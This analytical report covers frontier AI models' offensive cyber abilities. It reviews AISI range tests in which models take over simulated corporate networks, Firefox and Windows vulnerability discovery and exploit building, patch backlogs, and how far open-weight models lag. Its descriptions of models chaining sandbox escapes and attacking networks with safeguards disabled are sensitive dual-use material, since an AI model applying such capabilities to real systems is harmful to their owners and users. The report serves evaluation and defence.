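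AISI's doubling times come from tests with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knows that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved all but one of the long tasks on every attempt under the cap, and it solved the remaining one on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. But without a cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the old tasks hard enough to compare models from different years.

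A low token cap can also make progress look slower, because recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI reported in summer 2026 that raising the cap changes both how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. The Lyptus researchers also thought they were still underestimating the rate of progress.

The 4.7-month doubling time therefore describes how quickly models improve at short attempts on small budgets. An attacker who cares about one target can spend more. With larger budgets, the doubling time before Mythos Preview was probably shorter, although no source gives a reliable figure.

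### Attacks on whole networks

AISI allows models far more tokens on its ranges, up to 100 million per attempt, but Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

Opus 4.6 was the best model on The Last Ones before Mythos Preview. It completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the attack. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first completed 22 steps on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It did not solve Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

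AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between. A developer can therefore substantially improve a model's hacking ability without any public sign of it.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. AISI first reported 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Axios in early May, then reported 3 in a post later that month.

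Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, it is about 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview is probably better than GPT-5.5 on this range, but a difference of three successes could be luck. The improvement between versions is more convincing on Cooling Tower, where successes rose from zero to three and the earlier version had a clear sticking point.

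The number of completed attacks can also exaggerate how suddenly a model has improved. In a simplified attack of 32 equally hard steps, where one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would finish about 19% of its attempts, and one that succeeds 99% of the time would finish about 72%. In the real tests, models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, but a modest gain in reliability can still turn occasional success into regular success. The average number of steps completed changes more gradually, and on that measure Mythos Preview's first version improved on Opus 4.6 by six steps out of 32.

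For an attacker, though, finishing matters most. An intruder who gets stuck after 16 steps has not taken over the network, and might need a skilled person to continue if the model can't finish the attack.

### Zero Energy

By April AISI had concluded that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that it couldn't use them to tell the best models apart. It then built a series of harder ones. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

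The network in Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the one in The Last Ones and follows many recommended defensive practices. More fundamentally, AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find in the earlier ranges, whereas AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no intentional route in. The designers had tried to prevent likely attacks, so a model could succeed only by finding something they had missed.

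AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

| Model | Range | Full attacks |
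|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2 of 10) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
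| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The small number of runs matters less when the results are this lopsided, because twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, again at 95% confidence. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in connection with the tests, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

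The newer model was also much cheaper and faster. In the median run, GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing to take over the network, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At such prices, an attacker could afford many attempts, so real attackers seem even less likely to be limited to the low budgets behind AISI's doubling times.

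The jump from no successes to success on every attempt, between one OpenAI generation and the next, may partly reflect how small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. But AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. A model that can do this depends less on known tools, which probably matters more on a network without a planted weakness.

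AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results evidence of a rapid advance since April. That seems right, because a model that reliably takes over a better-protected network is clearly stronger than one that finishes The Last Ones in some attempts. The results also make it less likely that progress stalled after the jump in April. But they can't be converted into a doubling time, because Zero Energy differs from the older ranges in several ways at once and success on it can't be placed on AISI's scale for narrow tasks. It is still unclear whether the horizon now doubles every four months or every two.

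AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would find it harder to get the same help. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability when it launched the model in November. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach that threshold.

In another outside test, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at hacking overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

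Irregular's findings are compatible with AISI's, because a network that follows many good practices can still have gaps that a fully hardened one lacks. They also suggest that some hacking skills improve faster than others. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at getting into systems, but hardly better at evasion. Evasion matters most on monitored networks, and AISI's two older ranges had no one monitoring them and no penalty for setting off alarms.

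So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, the range cannot show whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

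## Vulnerabilities found and exploits built in real software

Mozilla's Firefox browser is a more realistic target than a puzzle or a cyber range. Hundreds of millions of people use it, its source code is public, and people had searched it for flaws for more than two decades before language models did. Several generations of models have now searched it, so their results can be compared on the same software.

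### Firefox, from Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Cyber

Anthropic chose Firefox after Claude Opus 4.5 nearly solved an existing benchmark of known flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first gave Opus 4.6 old versions of the browser, and it rediscovered many past vulnerabilities. The model might have read about those during training, so the team then asked it to find unknown flaws in the current version.

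The model reported its first vulnerability after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked it and sent it to Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. In two weeks it went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. All described real faults, but only 22 were recorded as vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in 2025. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla pulled in several engineering teams to deal with the reports, much as it would for a security incident.

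Mythos Preview then found 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in a single release, Firefox 150, in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month. It had fixed 420 over the previous 15 months, the sum of the monthly figures that Willison (2026) gives from Mozilla's chart.

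Mozilla rates a flaw high-severity when ordinary browsing can trigger it and attackers are often able to exploit flaws of that kind. It doesn't check whether they could exploit this one, so the rating doesn't mean that anyone has built an attack. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws, because Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage. Some of the new findings were ways out of the sandbox, but Mozilla's logs also contain many failed attempts at one type of escape, which an earlier redesign of the browser had blocked.

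Later models kept finding flaws in Firefox. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reports that the October release fixed 167 security bugs that OpenAI's tools had helped find. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model found 81 unknown high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox and showed that 30 known ones were worse than Mozilla had thought. Mythos Preview probably missed some of these 81 in the spring and newer code introduced the others, so defenders can't rely on a single search of a large program.

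The work of fixing vulnerabilities has grown as a result. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that security fixes took up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort in November, up from about 10% a year earlier, and that Google fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome in June.

### The model and the tools around it

Mozilla says the jump in April happened because the models had become much more capable and its engineers had become much better at using them. It doesn't say how much each contributed.

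In early experiments, Mozilla had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code and point out problems, but this produced too many false alarms to be practical. After Anthropic's reports in February, Mozilla built a harness, which is software that gives a model instructions and tools, on top of its existing fuzzing systems. In the harness, the model can write and run tests, so it can discard false alarms. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a particular file. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and help engineers track the bugs until they ship a fix.

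Mozilla built this system with Opus 4.6 and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. It fixed about 22 security bugs a month in 2025, then 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Opus 4.6 and the new harness may explain much of the initial threefold rise, and Mythos Preview much of the further five- to sixfold rise. These estimates are rough because Mozilla hasn't published how much computing it used each month, and the counts are based on when it shipped each fix, not when it found the bug.

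Of the 423 fixes in April, 271 were for the bugs Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150, 41 were for bugs reported by outsiders, and 111 were for other bugs Mozilla found itself. Mythos Preview also found about a third of those 111, but their fixes went into other releases. Other models in the same harness found another third, and older methods such as fuzzing found the rest. Mythos Preview thus accounts for roughly 308 of the fixes and other models in the harness for about 37. That ratio of eight to one overstates the difference in ability if, as seems likely, Mozilla ran its best model the most.

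### From a suspected flaw to an installed update

A model's output is only a description of a suspected flaw, often with a test that triggers it. Someone normally has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it matters for security and judge how severe it is. The remaining steps are to report the flaw, patch it and install the patch.

On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check the total, because the partners have published few details while fixes are pending.

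More is public about Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. If the rest were similar, just under 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

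In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recorded how many of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by then. The later figures come from the dashboard itself, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November, and include findings from Anthropic's other models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
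| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the reported flaws had gone through that review. Anthropic had sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom ask for unreviewed findings. So roughly 4,100 confirmed flaws seem to have been unreported at that point.

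Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported flaws. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched roughly 23. At that rate of patching, the flaws already reported would take nearly four years to fix. The real backlog is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, and some unreviewed reports will prove mistaken. Even so, if others catch up in 6 to 12 months, most of the backlog would still be unpatched.

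Reviewing and patching became the bottleneck because running more copies of a model speeds up only the search for flaws. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Organisations that own their code and pay people to maintain it have done much better. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws within one release, with more than 100 people contributing code. Business customers used an Anthropic security tool running Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, so early access helps least where maintainers have the least time. OpenAI had also shifted its emphasis towards patching by June, when it presented its security programme, *Daybreak* (2026), as a move beyond finding flaws to automating patches.

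### Building exploits

In Anthropic's first exploit test, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox and asked for programs that would exploit them to read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits that worked, but only in a test setting without the browser's sandbox.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded on 29 more attempts. According to *Firefox 147*, a description of the benchmark Anthropic made from this test, the model receives 50 categories of crashes and works against the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs on web pages. The 181 therefore counts successful attempts, not different flaws exploited. It shows that the model had become reliable at a task its predecessor almost never managed, but not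 how many flaws in Firefox it could have exploited.

The test also left out the sandbox, so none of the 181 exploits could on its own have taken over a user's computer. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

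The patch-gap study by Xiao and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison because it counts distinct flaws. The Firefox part used 18 published fixes to the JavaScript engine. Each model received the code change, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. It first had to produce an input that crashed only the unpatched copy, then turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file. Models got three attempts at each step, each limited to three million tokens.

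The second part used 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. To succeed fully, a model had to start as an ordinary user and gain complete control of the machine.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash the unpatched version | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
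| Firefox: working exploit | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Windows: crash the unpatched version | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Windows: complete control | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

The two models were fairly close at triggering flaws, but one was much better at exploiting them. Older models did worse than both on Firefox. Opus 4.5 could crash the engine with only 2 of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.6 built one exploit.

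Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and gained complete control through one rated "unlikely". The ratings predict what human attackers will manage, so they may become a poor guide to which patches can wait.

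Both parts are limited as forecasts of attacks. The Firefox exploits again worked against the engine alone, and the Windows ones require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own models with their safeguards off. But other developers' models have since become capable of similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits from published fixes.

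OpenAI's models also improved sharply. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber built exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness. GPT-6 Cyber exploited more than half of the 1,724 vulnerabilities it reproduced. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), OpenAI sent 304 critical results to the Linux developers with proposed fixes.

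### The case that Mythos Preview was oversold

Sceptics of Anthropic's account mainly argue that other models can find many of the same flaws, that the headline totals include more candidates than flaws confirmed to be dangerous, and that Mythos Preview added little in software people had already searched with AI.

The startup AISLE provided early evidence for the first objection when it reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. However, recognising a flaw in code that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it in a blind search, where the model has to pick it out from thousands of harmless spots and every wrong guess takes up a person's time.

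Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model recognises 90% of flawed functions but wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Over the whole program, it produces nine true reports and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its reports are right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.05% of sound functions, it would produce about five false reports, and nearly two-thirds of its reports would be right. Both versions would score 90% in a test that used only the ten flawed functions.

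*Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, tested other models on nine flaws that Anthropic credited to Mythos Preview. Several models could identify each flaw when pointed directly at it and told what to look for. In a blind test, a model received the name of the file to examine and could look at the rest of the source code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper MiMo each found four of the nine, without false alarms. Google's small open-weight Gemma 4 also found four, after extra attempts because its software kept crashing. One of those was a hard flaw that only Opus had found until then.

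These results support both sides, since cheap models matched expensive ones but no model came close to finding all nine flaws. However, nearly every model had only one attempt at each flaw, and the blog's author warns that the test proves nothing. The test also left out Mythos Preview. The author chose flaws that Mythos Preview was known to have found, without knowing how many attempts it had needed. Carlini and colleagues ran it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000, and found that system's most serious flaw and several dozen others. A weaker model with as many attempts might find much more than it does in one. If it had a 30% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, ten independent attempts would find that flaw 97% of the time.

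The second objection concerns what the totals count. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings as it stood in September. The ledger listed 202 fixed findings and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile that figure with the ledger's 202.

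Claude also tended to rate bugs as more severe than maintainers did. Among findings that also had a maintainer's rating in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Carlini and colleagues had reported in April that contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. That figure was probably too high, since reviewers of a larger sample in May confirmed only 62.4% of the high and critical ratings, and Garrity's figures imply a similar share. *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), by ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web-security service Let's Encrypt, likewise says that AI reports in 2026 usually describe a real bug but often misjudge its severity.

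By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed, which makes the share of valid findings harder to dispute. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it. The share of findings that are both new and serious is therefore lower than 94.2%.

The download tool curl is the main example for the third objection. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when they received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that the model was better at finding issues than earlier tools. The curl results are good evidence that older models, used well, can find most of what Mythos Preview finds in a small and heavily checked program.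 But Mozilla had already run Opus 4.6 in its harness on Firefox, and Mythos Preview still found hundreds more flaws. Firefox is far larger than curl, so it may have had more flaws left to find.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, ranks Anthropic's Mythos with the world's best security researchers but says that one of them could have found the same flaws. Mozilla doesn't claim that the model finds a new kind of flaw. TechSpot's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* describes the difference between the model and human researchers as one of cost and volume.

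Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and judged vulnerability discovery and exploit building separately. It called Mythos Preview a clear and large advance in building exploits, much better than GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, some people had thought the two models were about equal because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models scored near the maximum on several benchmarks. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a difference between them. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

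Epoch AI thought it unclear how much the model had advanced vulnerability discovery. Newly published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's usage credits also let partners search far more than before, and an older model might have produced a similar spike if used as heavily. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. The mixed record on severity makes the advantage in judgment less certain.

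One of Anthropic's own tests gives a rough comparison of the models when they do about the same amount of searching. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Opus 4.6 never reached the most severe grade, full control of the program, while Mythos Preview reached it ten times, so the newer model's ability to turn a fault into control was almost entirely new.

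Epoch AI's conclusion fits this evidence well. Anthropic's restriction makes most sense as a way to delay the spread of the ability to build exploits, because others were already finding serious flaws with other tools. For example, VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE had supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

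## How the lag behind the frontier is measured

The time Anthropic's restriction could gain depends on how far behind the other developers were. Most published estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the same calculation works for any developer behind the frontier, including a rival that sells a closed service.

Suppose a follower releases a model on date D, and the model scores S on some test. Its lag is

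lag = D − T(S)

where T(S) is the first date on which a closed model scored S or more. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this formula to the 23 open-weight models that had each beaten every earlier one on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the newest of them was GLM-5.2, with 51 points. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. The best closed model by then was Fable 5, with 60 points, which made the score gap 9 points.

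### Months and points

The lag and the score gap can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example.

| Month | Best closed model | New open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | None | | |
| 6 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 6 months |
| 9 | 115 | None | | |
| 12 | 130 | 115 | 15 | 3 months |
| 18 | 132 | 125 | 7 | 6 months |

Between months 6 and 12, closed models gain 30 points and the follower gains 25, so the score gap grows. But at month 12 the follower matches a closed model that is only three months old. Closed models then almost stop improving. By month 18 the follower has more than halved the score gap, but the first closed model to reach its level is six months old.

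Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. That is a large change, but it isn't enough to show whether followers now catch up faster.

Score gaps are also hard to compare over time if the test changes. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models at 54 points on 30 April, 6 points behind GPT-5.5. In yaroslavvb's June data, the best open-weight model scored only 51. Artificial Analysis revises the tests in its index from time to time, and scores from different versions aren't on the same scale, so the lower score doesn't mean that open-weight models got worse.

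### Lag at release and lag today

To avoid that problem, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the same firm's Progress Index instead. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an item response theory estimate, the same general method that Epoch AI uses for its index. For each major open-weight release, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high to the day the weights became public.

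Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Vonk, *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache*, 2026), 64 days before Moonshot released its weights.

When Raschka published the calculation on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had not changed and was still the best open-weight model, but 29 more days had passed since Fable 5.1 came out.

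The lag at release was 64 days, which is how long closed models were alone at the level of the best open-weight model before anyone could download it. The lag today is 93 days, which is how long ago the closed frontier was last no better than that model. Today's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

The current lag can be much longer than the lag at release when releases are far apart. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 27 July, 100 days before those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If no other open-weight model overtook it, the current lag reached 194 days by 3 November and averaged about 145 days over the period. The average was lower if GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 on this index in the meantime.

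The lag at release is the better test of Anthropic's expectation, which was about when an ability would first spread. The lag today better shows how old an attacker's best free tool is on a typical day.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
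| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

The lags in the table are Raschka's. For the first three models, the lag matches the number of days since OpenAI released the model in the last column. Amazon Ergo, with a score of 323, was the best American open-weight model but never the best in the world. Its 175-day lag therefore measures how far American developers of open-weight models trail, rather than how far attackers trail, since they can download the better Chinese model.

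Five releases are too few to reveal a trend, and even a single model's measured lag depends on the index used. Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, two points above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would be measured from the release of Opus 5.5, because Fable 5.1 had never scored as high as 55.

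### Epoch AI's averages

Epoch AI has twice used its Capabilities Index to estimate an average lag in general ability. The index suits this purpose because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, its underlying method makes no assumption about how ability grows over time.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of 3.5 months behind the frontier since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

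These averages cover very different cases. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Epoch AI found no lag for Llama 3.1 405B, because it matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, but Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. At least part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's rule, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's. Llama scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, which Epoch AI treated as a tie.

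The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI gave no confidence interval for the lag.

To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch AI drew new sets of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones and recalculated the index for each set. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a generous threshold. When the open-weight model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months.

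The stricter figure is closer to the plain formula, D − T(S), and fits the score gap better. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model with the highest score in Epoch AI's May data, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so the lag at release was at least 153 days, or about five months.

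According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. If that still holds, an 8-point gap means that the best closed models could handle tasks about three times as long.

The change from three months to four is weak evidence that followers fell further behind, because four months is well inside the first estimate's interval and the two estimates cover periods of very different length.

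### Public and private tests

A 2026 comparison of nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are kept secret, found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind the frontier on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

For most of the benchmarks, the comparison set a threshold at every 5% of the score. It measured the lag at each threshold as the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. That agrees with Raschka's figure of 130 days. The comparison used about 110 such crossings in total.

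One likely reason for the difference is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily towards public tests. They may fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, or they may keep adjusting a model until its public scores go up. Epoch AI has also seen open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and suspects this kind of adjustment. It warns that its estimates therefore probably understate the lag.

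Open-weight models may also be weaker on unfamiliar tasks in general, because the large closed developers have more business customers, more feedback from real use and probably more varied training data. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is consistent with this. It tested how well models could reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, a skill few developers are likely to have trained for. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

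Other explanations would make the private figure too high:

- Owners of private tests often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and faulty set-ups at those companies can lower a model's scores.
- OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, which may have raised closed models' scores.
- Testers often try fewer open-weight models than closed ones, so they may miss the first open-weight model able to cross a threshold.
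- The private tests cover different skills. All the benchmarks that the comparison classed as reasoning were private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like a weakness on private tests.

Some of the difference is therefore probably an artefact. But training towards public tests and weakness on new tasks would both matter to users, since real work is rarely in a benchmark. The lag on real tasks could be even longer than on private tests, because developers also train for the general kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

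Coding may be an exception. In the blog post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the AI company Doubleword calculated lags on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed just under five months, but the lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew moderately. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. A single average for general ability can therefore overstate the lag in coding while understating it elsewhere.

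The methods also produce different trends. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The comparison of public and private tests found that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. Part of this conflict comes from the choice of starting model. DeepSeek released R1, which was much closer to the frontier, 25 days after V3, so the lag shrinks in an estimate that starts from V3 and grows in one that starts from R1. Because the trend is this sensitive to the starting point, it is a poor basis for extrapolating the lag to zero.

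### Which dates count

Both dates in the formula can be chosen in more than one way. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's service on 23 October, 52 days behind Fable 5.1, and this is the right date for measuring how soon a second developer offered the ability. The 64-day figure uses the later date on which the weights were released, which is the right date for measuring how soon safeguards stopped being enforceable.

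The choice of date for the closed model can make a bigger difference. Epoch AI's data list 20 December 2024 as the date OpenAI's o3 was first published and 16 April 2025 as the date OpenAI released the version that Epoch AI tested. Counting from the earlier date adds 117 days to the lag of any model that later matched o3.

Restricted models make the choice even harder. A calculation like Raschka's, which uses only publicly available models, leaves out Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff could use a first early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April.

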